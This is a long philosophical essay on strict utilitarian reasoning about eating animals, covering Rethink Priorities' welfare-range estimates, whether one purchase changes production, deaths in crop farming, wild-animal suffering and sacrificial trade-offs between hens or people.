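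The researchers made two more adjustments. Some animals can see a light flickering at speeds where people see a steady glow, which may mean they have more moments of experience per second. The team gave this possibility partial weight, which is why an animal can score above the human value of 1. They also multiplied each range by the probability that the species is sentient, meaning that it feels anything at all. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives average probabilities of about 88% for chickens and 91% for cows.

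The table below shows the results that Rethink Priorities published in 2023, with the probability of sentience already included.

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
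| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The intervals are so wide that a shrimp's welfare range could be zero or larger than a person's. The researchers found it implausible that bees should rank above salmon, but they kept the result because they had no principled way to correct it.

The median of 0.332 for chickens compares the intensity of their feelings with that of human feelings at a single moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because lives also differ in length. An animal with half the human range and a ten-year lifespan has one sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a person who lives to eighty.

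The project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, describes its results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". It uses a simpler set of three models: one with 60% of the weight adds up 48 traits, another with 30% relies on features of the brain, and the last, with 10%, assumes that all species have equal ranges. The average for pigs (0.44) is lower than the earlier median, while those for chickens (0.40), carp (0.24) and shrimp (0.08) are higher. Fischer said in 2025 that the team now stood behind only what was in the book, but the older figures were still on the organisation's website in August 2026. In *New Open Access Book*, he defends the looser claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than ours.

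### The value of a lost life

A welfare range is only one part of what an animal loses by dying. A hedonist can estimate the whole loss with this formula:

value of the lost life = probability of sentience × welfare range × average quality of life × years lost

The probability of sentience is the chance that the animal feels anything. The welfare range is the distance between the worst and the best it can feel, if it is sentient, as a fraction of the same distance for a human. The average quality of life covers the remaining years the animal would have had, and runs from −1, the worst it can feel, through 0 to 1, the best. The years lost are how much longer it would have lived if nobody had killed it. The result is in years of healthy human life.

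Rethink Priorities' published figures already include sentience, so it is easy to count it twice. The chicken's 0.332, for example, already combines the first two factors (roughly 0.88 × 0.38).

The third factor is the hardest to estimate. *Weighing Animal Welfare* notes that the usual tools for assessing welfare compare animals within a species. They can show that one flock of chickens has fewer foot sores than another, but they can seldom show that the birds' lives are a fifth as good as a chicken's life could be, or whether those lives are good at all.

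### 200 chickens or one cow

Rethink Priorities published no estimate for cows, so the cow in this example gets an assumed value of 0.5 for the first two factors, close to the pig's. Suppose that she would have lived another fifteen years and each chicken another five, all at a quality of 0.2. These numbers are invented too. The losses are

one cow: 0.5 × 0.2 × 15 = 1.5 years

200 chickens: 200 × 0.332 × 0.2 × 5 = 66.4 years

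On these figures, killing the chickens is 44 times worse. Here is how the result shifts when only one of the chicken's numbers changes.

| Change | Loss from 200 chickens | Loss from one cow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 1.5 |
| Chicken figure at its 95th percentile (0.869) | 173.8 | 1.5 |
| Chicken figure at its 5th percentile (0.002) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Each chicken loses only a week | 0.26 | 1.5 |
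| The chickens' remaining years would be bad (−0.2) | −66.4 | 1.5 |

The ranking reverses if the chicken figure falls below 0.0075, which is inside the published interval. But anyone who thinks chickens feel that little probably has a reason, and the reason may apply to cows too. Suppose she goes entirely by neuron count. A chicken has about 0.26% as many neurons as a person, and a pig has 0.5%. If the cow gets the pig's figure, the losses shrink to about half a year for the chickens and five days for the cow, so the chickens still lose far more. To reverse the ranking, she would need a reason to think cows feel far more than chickens. Rethink Priorities puts a 70% probability on the claim that none of the four farmed vertebrates it studied has a welfare range more than double that of any other, given hedonism and sentience. Cows were not among the four, but it would be surprising if they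 were very different.

The comparison is similar for years of life lost. The cow's loss is greater if each chicken would have lived less than about six weeks longer, which could easily be true on a farm that was about to slaughter them. But if the cow was also due for slaughter, she loses little time too. If every animal had a week left, the chickens' total loss would be about 130 times the cow's.

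Whether the chickens' remaining years would be good or bad matters most. If they would be bad, killing the chickens prevents suffering and counts as a benefit of 66 years. A larger welfare range then strengthens the case for killing them, because it means their deaths prevent more suffering.

This doesn't mean she should buy chicken. A meat chicken lives for about seven weeks, and if those weeks are as bad as the ones ahead, 200 birds go through the equivalent of 1.8 years of suffering before they die, which is more than the cow loses by dying. If buying chicken leads farmers to hatch more birds, then on the total view the harm lies in creating them, and killing them only limits it. The negative sign also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a sanctuary were ready to take the birds and could give them decent lives, killing them would be a loss.

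### Disputes about the estimates

The cow and chicken comparison holds over a wide range of estimates, but many other comparisons do not. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the main model records only whether a species has a trait, not how much of it. Shrimp and bonobos both count as social, though bonobos surely have far more complicated social lives. A longer list of traits might also widen the gaps between species, because cleverer animals probably have more of the narrow abilities that the model's list of 48 leaves out.

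Fischer accepted these limitations in his reply to Brobin but noted that scoring traits by degree would lower some estimates, while filling the gaps in research would raise others, especially for fish and flies, which lose marks for traits nobody has studied. He doesn't know which correction would be larger.

The most common alternative is to compare neuron counts. A pig has about a two-hundredth of a person's neurons, but the project assigns it about half of a person's welfare range, and critics think the project should have given neuron counts more weight. Brobin finds neuron counts questionable too. Many neurons may deal with tasks such as arithmetic that have nothing to do with feeling, and neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. Fischer adds that giving neuron counts more weight would change the results less than people expect. Even a 20% chance that animals have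 no welfare range at all would lower the average by only a fifth.

That reply depends on taking an ordinary average, in which one model's tiny estimate can never lower the result very far. Grilo (2025), in *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, prefers the geometric mean, which multiplies the neuron ratio by Rethink Priorities' estimate and takes the square root. This lowers the chicken's value from 0.332 to 0.029 and the shrimp's from 0.031 to 0.00017. The two pieces of evidence are the same, but the method of combining them changes the shrimp's value by a factor of 180, and no experiment on shrimp could show which method is right.

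Assuming hedonism also raises the estimates for animals. If friendship, knowledge and achievement make a life better in themselves, people may have much more to gain and lose than chickens do. Rethink Priorities argues that dropping hedonism would cut its animal estimates by about two thirds but not by much more, since pleasure and pain matter on almost any view of welfare. That would lower the chicken's estimate to about 0.11, and killing the 200 chickens would still be worse than killing the cow. Critics who think a chicken's life lacks most of what is good in a human life will want a far bigger cut.

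Some critics suspect the researchers of bias. Several had a history of defending animals, and none seems to have been a public sceptic. Fischer, who had worked on animal issues for about twelve years, admitted that he was not above motivated reasoning, though he had also criticised bad arguments on the animals' side. He answered that the team's decisions should be judged by whether they were wrong, not by whom they favoured. Some went against animals, since the team treated humans as certain to have every trait, ignored senses that people lack, such as the ability to detect magnetic fields, and scored unknown traits as absent. This is a fair reply, but it does not show that a team of sceptics would have reached similar numbers.

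The remaining complaint is false precision. Figures such as 0.332 look like measurements, but they depend on models, traits and weights that people chose. The equality model alone, with 10% of the weight, guarantees even the simplest sentient animal an average of at least 0.1. Fischer calls the models "toy models" that no one should trust on their own, and says he never took the precise numbers all that seriously. He thinks the numbers make sense only alongside a general argument that hedonism leads to small differences between species, and a policy of not assuming differences that nobody can justify. Someone who puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a shrimp's pain is anything like ours will start from much lower numbers. Fischer replies that we should have low confidence in the alternatives too.

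A strict utilitarian has to decide what to eat before this dispute is settled. She can act on the estimates when all the values she takes seriously give the same answer, as they largely do for the cow and the chickens. When they give different answers, she is choosing an exchange rate between species as much as discovering one.

### When small animals take over the total

About 24 billion chickens are alive on farms at any one time, and Grilo uses a Rethink Priorities estimate of 230 billion farmed shrimp for 2020. Multiplying each population by the species' welfare range, measured relative to a person's, gives a rough idea of how much is at stake.

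| Source of the welfare ranges | Chickens | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' 2023 medians | 8.0 billion | 7.1 billion |
| The book's averages | 9.6 billion | 18.4 billion |
| Grilo's geometric means | 0.7 billion | 0.04 billion |

In the first two rows, the weighted total for farmed shrimp is comparable to the human population of about 8.2 billion, even though each shrimp counts for only a few per cent of a person. In the last row, the shrimp total is very small compared with the total for chickens. These figures measure how much welfare could be at stake, not how well the animals are doing, but the choice of which animals to help first still depends on which row is right.

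How donors divide their money between species depends on these comparisons. Laing (2025) argues in *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* that if the published moral weights are roughly right, helping smaller animals does more good than helping larger ones, provided the donor doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing. In *Science, Suffering, and Shrimp*, Velzeboer (2025) used ChatGPT to help review the evidence that shrimp have experiences rather than merely sense damage, and was sceptical. Matt Ball, who published the review on his blog, complained that advocacy for shrimp had raised more money in a few months than One Step for Animals, a charity that campaigns for chickens, had received in over eleven years.

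The problem is worse for smaller creatures. There are roughly 10²¹ nematodes, tiny worms that live mostly in soil and on the seabed. Rethink Priorities had calculated a welfare range for them on two of its nine early models. Grilo counted the other seven models as zero and still got a welfare range of 0.003. Multiplied by the number of worms, this makes nematodes about 400 million times as important as humanity. The same method makes bacteria more important still. Grilo thinks these ranges are much too high, but expects microorganisms to dominate the total anyway. The resulting advice is to support more farmland, because it probably holds fewer microorganisms than the land it replaces, and the microorganisms' lives may be bad. Grilo puts the chance that this does any good at about 50%.

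Fischer replied that the models were never meant for creatures whose chance of sentience is extremely low, although he could not give a precise cut-off. They were meant for questions that people face, such as whether hens matter so much more than carp that a charity should put hens first. That limit is reasonable, but a strict utilitarian has to count every creature that might feel, whether or not the models cover it. To keep nematodes from outweighing humanity, she has to value each one at less than about one 120-billionth of a person, and it is hard to see what evidence could make her that sure. She could adopt a policy of ignoring very small probabilities, but then she would no longer be simply multiplying each value by its probability and adding up the results.

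### Huge animal populations and happier humans

Putting every species on one scale also affects how many animals there should be. Parfit showed that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. This follows because enough small amounts of happiness add up to more than any large amount.

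The philosopher O'Brien argues that once animals are included, the total view may favour huge animal populations over happier humans. The numbers needed are not far-fetched. Suppose ten billion people live at a quality of 0.8, which makes 8 billion years of healthy human life every year. Chickens with lives half as good as a chicken's can be would each add 0.332 × 0.5 = 0.166 of a healthy human year annually, so about 48 billion of them would match the human total. That is twice as many as farms hold now, though farmed chickens today may not have good lives at all. It would take about 520 billion shrimp, again a little over twice the present number.

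The people in Parfit's larger population have lives that are only just worth living, and much of the repugnance comes from imagining such a life. The chickens in O'Brien's version have good lives for chickens, so some people may mind it less. Others will mind it more, because a world that replaced people with chickens would lose music, science and friendship, which count on a hedonist's scale only for the pleasure they bring.

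A lower welfare range does not remove the problem. Grilo's figure for chickens raises the number of birds needed from 48 billion to about 550 billion, but the total view sets no limit on how many there can be. The prior-existence view avoids the problem, but it ignores miserable birds as well as happy ones. Holding that no number of contented chickens can make up for the loss of human lives would mean giving one species' welfare more weight than another's. Rethink Priorities considers this very hard to defend, and a strict utilitarian has ruled it out from the start. Large flocks do need people to look after them, but this only sets a minimum number of farmers.

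## Estimating how many deaths one choice causes

Even if a shopper knows how bad a chicken's death is, she still has to estimate how many chickens die because she buys one. A strict utilitarian calculates the expected number of deaths by multiplying the deaths in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then adding the results. This number can be above zero even though the bird in the shop is already dead and farmers are unlikely to notice a single sale.

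### One chicken in an order of 100

Suppose a shop orders chickens in batches of 100 and sends for a new batch each time it has sold the last one. Ninety-nine sales out of 100 change nothing, and the hundredth brings in another 100 birds. A customer who has no idea where the count stands has a 1 in 100 chance of making that sale, so

expected deaths = (1/100 × 100) + (99/100 × 0) = 1

The size of the batch cancels out. If the shop ordered 1,000 at a time, the customer would be ten times less likely to trigger an order, but the order would be ten times larger.

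Singer adopted this argument after giving up a simpler one. In his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*, he had assumed that each new vegetarian lowers demand and so reduces the number of animals that farmers breed. Several critics convinced him that the loss of one customer among millions is too small to have that effect. He replied in 1980 that the loss of many customers must make a difference, so there must be thresholds somewhere in the market. Perhaps only one new vegetarian in 10,000 crosses a threshold, but that one saves 100,000 birds. He didn't know the true figures and thought this didn't matter, because a utilitarian values a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds exactly as much as the certainty of saving ten.

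### Whether spare stock absorbs the purchase

The argument assumes that the customer could be anywhere between one threshold and the next. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks she can often tell that she is unlikely to be near a threshold. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so one extra sale could cause 5,000 extra T-shirts. The expected effect of that sale would be one T-shirt if its chance of doing so were 1 in 5,000, but the chance is far smaller because sales have never come near 18,000.

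Budolfson believes the meat trade works much the same way. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that expires and becomes pet food or animal feed. He argues that these buffers can be small as long as they are reliable, because the effect of a single customer's choice has to pass through all of them. Ranchers add another buffer, since many raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, and a one-cent change in the price of beef would barely affect the size of their herds.

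He also notes the odd implication that if buffers make a purchase harmless, factory farmers could make their meat acceptable to utilitarians by breeding and wasting so many more animals that no single customer could make a difference.

McMullen and Halteman (2018) reply in *Against Inefficacy Objections* that a customer can't tell from a supermarket's waste how close she is to a threshold. Her effect depends on how the shop sets its orders. A shop that always orders 400 chickens, however many it sells, is like Richard. Suppose another shop orders 110 chickens for every 100 it sold the week before. It always has spare stock, yet one sale fewer cuts its next order by 1.1 birds on average, so the buffer slightly increases the customer's effect. Modern supermarkets are closer to the second shop because they record each sale at the checkout and reorder automatically.

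Sales also add up over time, whereas votes don't carry over to the next election. If a customer leaves a chicken on the shelf and the shop reorders anyway, it has one more bird in stock the next time it decides how many to order. Budolfson has to stipulate that Richard's T-shirts fall apart after a month to prevent unsold stock from carrying over in this way. Fresh chicken doesn't keep for long either, but the shop keeps its sales records, so a missed sale can still affect later orders.

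McMullen and Halteman accept that most ranchers ignore small price changes. In a competitive industry, though, some producers are always close to quitting, and they do respond. A large American chicken grower raises about 329,000 birds a year, or 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay one grower's delivery by a day, a customer has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of preventing 900 birds from being raised, so the expected reduction is again one bird. This illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it, because the 1 in 900 chance depends on the assumption that a purchase is equally likely to fall at any point between two thresholds.

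Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2024) support that assumption in *Counting Your Chickens*. Production data show that big changes in how much chicken people buy change how many birds farmers raise. A big change is made up of single purchases, so each purchase must have a substantial effect on average. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens everyone else will buy usually has no reason to think that her own purchase matters much less than the average. *Counting Your Chickens* accepts that some purchases are exceptions.

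The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends utilitarianism in a different way. Budolfson objects that the theory fails by its own standards because it lets each person do what it condemns when everyone does it. But a buffer that absorbs one person's choice will also absorb a small group's. If it takes a million vegetarians to exceed the buffers and only a thousand people are ever likely to become vegetarian, the thousand will have no effect together either, so a utilitarian should give the group the same advice as each member. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that giving up meat saves any chickens.

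### How far production falls

Economists have tried to estimate the effect directly. *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?*, a forum post, cites an agriculture professor's book for the estimate that when someone gives up a pound of chicken, total consumption falls by 0.76 pounds in expectation. Other people eat the rest because lower demand makes chicken cheaper. *How much does consumption affect production?* questions how useful short-term estimates like this are, and argues that production should follow consumption roughly one for one in the long run. McMullen and Halteman expect the same, because farmers with thin profit margins can't keep selling at a lower price.

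Barrett and Raskoff, in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* (2023), find the attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. Instead of estimating her effect, a shopper can ask how small it would have to be for buying the chicken to be the better choice. Using the figures from the comparison with the cow, a meat chicken's suffering is equivalent to 0.332 × 0.2 × 49 days, or about 78 hours, of healthy human life.

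Suppose the extra pleasure of eating the chicken instead of beans is worth an hour, which is generous. Then buying it is better only if the purchase adds less than 1/78 of a chicken to production, about a sixtieth of the 0.76 estimate. Budolfson thinks the effect could easily be that small. For a supermarket that reorders by computer, between 0.75 and 1 chicken seems a much better guess.

Schwarz (2025), in *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, suggests that replies to the objection may better support the claim that being vegan is good than the claim that it is a duty. A strict utilitarian can't take this middle position, because if giving up chicken has the best expected total of all her options, she ought to do it.

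### Mice in the wheat

Growing plants kills animals too. In 2003 the animal scientist Steven Davis estimated that crop farming kills 15 field animals per hectare every year. He concluded that people who want to do the least harm should eat some beef from cattle that graze on pasture, since tractors and harvesters pass over pasture less often and one large animal supplies a great deal of food. Lamey calls this position "burger veganism" in *The New Animal Debate*.

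Davis based the estimate on two studies. One tracked wood mice during a grain harvest and found that 52% died. The other found that 77% of the rats in Hawaiian sugar cane died at harvest. Davis took a death rate of about 60% and multiplied it by 25 animals per hectare.

Lamey pointed out that sugar cane takes two years to grow, so the annual death rate for the rats was 38.5%, not 77%. Correcting this alone would lower the estimate from 15 deaths per hectare to about 11. He also argued that killing a cow on purpose is worse than killing a mouse by accident. This argument depends on the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that someone merely foresees. A strict utilitarian rejects the doctrine and judges both deaths by what the animals lose.

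The wood mice mattered more to the estimate than the rats did. Fischer and Lamey (2018), in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture*, re-examined how the mice had died. The original researchers had put radio collars on 33 mice, and 17 died, but the combine harvester killed only one. Owls, weasels and other predators killed the other 16 after the harvest removed the mice's cover.

A strict utilitarian also counts the mice that owls kill, but she needs to know how many animals would have died without the harvest. Fischer and Lamey think the owls would probably have eaten other animals elsewhere. If so, the harvest changed which animals died, but only about one in 17 of the deaths was additional, and Davis's estimate of 15 deaths per hectare falls to 0.9.

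Other studies suggest that animals often leave the field instead of dying. In central Argentina, the number of grass mice fell in the fields after harvest and rose along the edges, which the researchers attributed to movement, not deaths. In South Dakota cornfields, mouse numbers stayed the same or rose slightly. Fischer and Lamey found only three studies documenting deaths that farm machinery might have caused. Those studies recorded 31 deaths in total, including the 17 Hawaiian rats. The Hawaiian growers also used unusual harvesting machines, and the last sugar mill there closed in 2016.

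But Davis's figure may also be too low. It covers one species and one pass of one machine, while farmers also plough, plant and spray. One study found 90 to 362 voles per hectare in bean and wheat fields, and ploughing with discs seemed to cut their numbers by three quarters.

### From 7.3 billion deaths to 127.5 million

Poison could kill far more animals than machinery. The Australian scientist Michael Archer estimated that growing grain in Australia kills at least 100 mice per hectare a year. He assumed that a plague of 500 mice per hectare strikes every four years and that farmers poison 80% of them:

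500 × 0.8 ÷ 4 = 100

The average of 100 and Davis's 15 is 57.5 animal deaths per hectare. Multiplying that by the 127.5 million hectares that American farmers harvest gives 7.3 billion deaths a year. Americans slaughter about 9 billion chickens a year, so on this estimate a vegan diet would seem to cause a great many deaths too.

Fischer and Lamey set out this calculation but consider the result clearly too high. Plagues break out about every four years somewhere in a large region, but not on every farm in it. In any one year they affect between 100,000 and 500,000 of Australia's 22 million hectares of grain, or 2.3% at most. The plagues also damage pasture, so farmers poison mice to protect livestock farms as well as wheat.

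Fischer and Lamey's corrected figure for Australian grain is 1.27 mice per hectare. Averaging it with Davis's figure, excluding deaths from predators, gives about one death per hectare, or 127.5 million a year in the United States. This correction seems to go too far. They multiply 2.3% by 55 deaths, but Archer's formula gives 100, which is already an average over four years. If farmers poison 400 mice per hectare on 2.3% of the land, they kill about nine for every hectare of grain. If they poison only 100,000 hectares, the lower estimate, they kill about two. Using nine instead of 1.27 raises the average to five deaths per hectare, and Fischer and Lamey say that at five some arguments for eating meat may still have promise.

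### Deaths per million calories

Deaths per million calories are a better guide to what to eat than deaths per hectare, because a hectare of wheat feeds far more people than a hectare of grass. A million calories would feed one person for about fourteen months.

The first diet in this example contains only plants, and the second gets a fifth of its calories from grass-fed beef. The yields are round assumptions. A hectare of crops produces 8 million calories a year, and a hectare of pasture produces 250,000 calories of beef. One steer supplies 500,000 calories, so a million calories of beef takes two steers and four hectares of pasture.

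| Deaths per hectare of crops | Deaths per hectare of pasture | Plants only | One fifth beef |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 57.5 | 0 | 7.2 | 6.2 |

The last row uses the average of Davis's and Archer's uncorrected figures. On these yields, the diet with beef causes fewer deaths only if

deaths per hectare of crops > 16 + (32 × deaths per hectare of pasture)

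So even if no wild animals died on pasture, crop farming would have to kill more than 16 animals per hectare before beef caused fewer deaths. If one animal died per hectare of pasture, crop farming would have to kill more than 48. Pasture deaths are unlikely to be zero, because cattle often eat hay in winter. One study that Fischer and Lamey cite found that mowing hay fields killed 94% of the bobolinks, a small North American blackbird.

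The table counts a steer and a mouse as one death each, though the steer probably loses many more years of life. Weighting the deaths by welfare range and years lost would generally make the comparison more favorable to plant foods.

None of this supports eating animals that are fed grain. If 200 chickens supply as much food as one steer, a million calories of chicken takes 400 birds. Those birds also eat several calories of crops for each calorie of meat, so a higher estimate of crop deaths adds more deaths per calorie to chicken than to bread. Lusk and Norwood (2009), in *Some Economic Benefits and Costs of Vegetarianism*, calculate that a large shift away from meat would significantly reduce the amount of corn farmers grow.

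Insects could change all these figures. By a conservative estimate, a hectare of farmland contains more than 200 million of them. Fischer and Lamey suppose that only one in 100 belongs to a species that might be sentient, that each of those species has a one in ten chance of being sentient, and that pesticides kill a tenth of the insects. That still gives 20,000 expected deaths of sentient insects per hectare, or 2,500 per million calories of crops, which makes the number of mice killed negligible by comparison.

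### Harms beyond the field

A farm also affects animals that never go near its crops. *Animal Harms and Food Production* (Hampton, Hyndman et al., 2021) lists 21 kinds of harm and shows which apply to each of 16 ways of producing food. Some are familiar, such as slaughter and transport, but most affect wild animals, and many are accidental. Bats and birds get tangled in the nets over orchards. Fertiliser runs into rivers and uses up the oxygen that fish need. In India, vultures died after feeding on dead cattle that farmers had treated with the painkiller diclofenac. In Australia's Murrumbidgee valley, the number of waterbirds fell by 90% in 19 years as people dammed rivers for irrigation.

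Hampton and colleagues conclude that intensive animal farming that relies on crops, such as dairy, probably causes the widest range of harms, and that gathering local wild plants, mushrooms or seaweed causes the narrowest. They note that they rank the breadth of harms, not their intensity. A strict utilitarian also needs to know the intensity, because a food that harms animals in fifteen minor ways may be better than one that harms them in two terrible ways. Hampton and colleagues also repeat Archer's figure of 100 mice per hectare, although Fischer, a co-author, had helped correct it three years earlier.

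Still, the list is useful for checking what a calculation leaves out. The table above has no column for poisoned owls or drained wetlands, and a shopper can't supply those numbers herself.

### Whether fewer wild animals would be better

So far every animal death has counted as a loss. But a mouse or a frog produces many young, and most die soon after birth from hunger, cold, disease or predators, with little time for pleasures that could make up for a painful death. Several writers have inferred that for most wild animals, living may be worse than never having existed.

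One of them, Brian Tomasik, who runs the website Reducing Suffering, has argued that farming may therefore reduce suffering. If a field supports fewer wild animals than the forest or grassland it replaced, fewer are born to die young. Fischer and Lamey take this possibility seriously and say that if anything is wrong with crop farming, the problem may be that it causes too few deaths.

The effect on the total is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a hectare of wheat kills 15 mice a year, and each death costs one unit of welfare. Suppose also that the field prevents the births of 500 small animals whose lives would each have contained one tenth of a unit more suffering than pleasure. On the total view, the hectare's effect is

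−15 + (500 × 0.1) = +35

and the wheat does good. If those 500 lives would have been slightly good instead, the result is −65. Nothing about the harvest has changed between the two sums. On the prior-existence view, the 500 animals drop out, because they would exist only if the land stayed wild, and the result is −15.

A person who accepts the first sum has to revise her view of land clearing as well as wheat. Hampton and colleagues treat land clearing as one of the great harms of farming, but on Tomasik's argument, clearing a forest for cattle could be one of its benefits, despite the terrible deaths of the animals bulldozed there. The same reversal led Grilo to favour farmland because of its effect on soil microorganisms.

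Both steps of the argument have weak points. Farming doesn't always reduce wild populations, and the Argentine researchers noted that it had increased some rodents by giving them more food and fewer predators. It is also very hard to tell whether a typical mouse's life is good or bad. Counting how many young die is not enough, since a death in the first hour may involve little feeling, while a survivor may have months of eating, playing and sleeping in a warm nest. These problems make the size and direction of the effect uncertain, but they don't entitle a utilitarian to set it at zero.

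### Cluelessness

Some effects are impossible to estimate. Suppose the shopper skips the meat counter and gets home five minutes early. She delays a neighbour at the gate, he eats dinner later, and he and his wife conceive a different child. That child's descendants will eat, farm and vote for centuries. The difference this makes to how many animals live and die will almost certainly be far larger than one chicken, and nobody can know whether it will raise or lower those numbers.

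Philosophers call this cluelessness. If an act is right only when it has the best consequences, and most of its consequences are unknowable, then nobody ever knows whether an act is right. Hájek raises a further problem in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. Comparing the consequences of two acts seems to require a fact about everything that would have happened, perhaps until the end of history, if the person had chosen the other act, and there may be no such fact.

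The best utilitarian reply is to judge acts by their expected results, not their actual ones. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an article on the website utilitarianism.net, uses the philosopher James Lenman's distinction between visible consequences, which people can know something about, and invisible ones, which they can't. The neighbour's child might have a descendant who abolishes factory farming or one who doubles its size. The shopper has no reason to think either more likely if she buys the chicken than if she doesn't, so these possibilities cancel out when she weights each by its probability. She can then decide by the visible consequences alone.

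This works for the neighbour's child because the shopper knows nothing that favours one side, but it doesn't work for wild animals, because she knows a little about them. She has some reason to think that more farmland means fewer mice, some reason to think that it sometimes means more, and some evidence about how mice live and die. Those considerations don't mirror each other, so she can't assume that they cancel. She has to put a number on them, and two reasonable people could choose numbers with opposite signs.

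### Everyday choices that stay clear

Choices are clearest when they leave the amount of farmland and the number of animals about the same. A household that will kill its rats regardless should use good snap traps instead of poison, whether or not wild rats have good lives. Someone who is going to buy beef anyway should prefer a slaughterhouse that follows Temple Grandin's designs, which keep out the loud noises, bright lights and shadows that frighten cattle. This reduces the cattle's fear without changing how many die or how much land they use.

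Food that would otherwise go to waste is nearly as easy to assess. Eating a leftover chicken sandwich has no effect on farms unless the caterer bases orders on how much people finish. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that vegans are even obliged to eat animals killed on the road, since every meal of roadkill replaces crops whose production kills field animals. Lamey (2017), in *Review of The Moral Complexities of Eating Meat*, objects that if this became the norm, families might drive instead of fly in the hope of hitting a deer. That is a fair objection to a general practice, but it hardly applies to a person who comes across a dead deer once.

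She can also ignore most of her other spending. The philosopher Ted Warfield pointed out that paying a phone bill supports factory farms too, because the phone company's employees buy chicken with their wages. McMullen and Halteman estimate that a $100 phone bill adds about 1.6 cents to spending on meat and eggs, whereas $100 spent on chicken adds $100.

Beans are a better choice than factory-farmed chicken on almost every estimate. This holds even if crop deaths are high, because chickens eat crops too, and even if a shopper affects production only a tenth as much as economists think. Chicken would be better only if the extra fields that grow its feed prevented more wild-animal suffering than the chickens went through. Anyone who believed that would have to compare buying chicken with every other way of reducing wild-animal suffering, and a way that makes chickens suffer is unlikely to be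 the best.

The choice between beans and grass-fed beef is much less clear. In most rows of the table, the two diets differ by less than one death in fourteen months, and beef uses so much more land that any effect of that land use on wild animals could outweigh the difference in either direction.

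## Killing some animals to save more, and paying to offset a death

Anyone who chooses beans over beef accepts the deaths of some mice in order to spare a steer. That trade is hard to judge because nobody knows how many mice die, so it helps to start with a case where the numbers are certain. Five hens have caught a fatal virus. A vet can cure them with a serum, but only by killing a sixth, healthy hen to make it. Each of the six will have four more good years if she survives, and the killing is painless. The losses, in good years, are

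kill the healthy hen: 4

let the five die: 5 × 4 = 20

A strict utilitarian vet who can save five hens only by killing a healthy sixth has to kill it, and would do wrong by letting the five die. Equal losses count equally whichever hen bears them, losses to different hens add up, and no constraint forbids killing the sixth.

The calculation depends on the total amount of happy life, not the number of hens. If the five sick hens were old and would live only six more months each once cured, curing them would add two and a half years of life, but killing the healthy hen would take away four, so the vet should leave the healthy hen alone. On the total view, it also matters whether the farmer replaces hens that die. If he immediately replaces each one with an equally happy hen, the henhouse will hold six contented hens whatever the vet does, and she has no reason to prefer either option.

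### The same argument with people

The same argument applies if the six are people instead of hens. Suppose a doctor can save five patients only by killing one healthy person, and each of the six has forty good years ahead if they survive. Killing the healthy person loses 40 good years and letting the patients die loses 200, so the same premises require the doctor to kill.

Singer accepts at least one case of this kind. He wrote in *Animal Liberation* that it would be right to carry out a fatal experiment on a brain-damaged human if it were the only way to save several lives. Korsgaard quotes the passage in *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* to show that the utilitarian defence of animal experiments also justifies some experiments on people.

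Utilitarians usually reply, much as Bentham did about murder, that killing people spreads fear. If doctors killed some patients to save others, sick people would stay away from hospitals. Hens don't know when a vet kills some of them to save others, so the practice doesn't spread fear among them. Reducing Suffering's *I'm Not Speciesist; I'm Just Utilitarian* similarly argues that utilitarians have good reasons to follow strict rules about people, and that many of these reasons apply only in human society.

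This explains why a utilitarian would not want doctors to behave like the vet. But it makes the case against killing a patient depend largely on who finds out. If the doctor could act in secret and the victim had no family, the killing would still yield the 160 extra years, without most of the side effects.

It also makes the theory harder to live by openly. A vet could tell her clients how she decides about hens and many would still bring her their birds, but a doctor who announced the same policy for patients would soon have none. The doctor could promise never to kill a patient because such promises have the best results, but she would still believe that breaking the promise was right whenever that would have better results.

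### Rules against sacrificing people, animals or both

Many people would kill the hen but not the patient. Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, called this position "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Immanuel Kant held that people are ends in themselves, whom others may not treat as mere tools. On this view, nobody may sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, but people may sacrifice an animal if other animals or people gain more than it loses. Nozick meant this only to forbid sacrifices whose benefits don't exceed the animal's loss, so the vet may kill the healthy hen but doesn't have to.

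Much of the slogan's appeal is that it places animals between people and stones. Nozick thought it "too minimal" and did not adopt it. He pointed out that it would forbid causing a person slight discomfort to spare 10,000 animals excruciating suffering. It would also let people sacrifice animals almost without limit if they always gained more from an animal's death than the animal lost. He also doubted that utilitarianism is the whole truth even about animals, since it seems to allow killing them painlessly and replacing them. He asked whether breeders might create animals that were contented slaves, and whether domestication had already done so.

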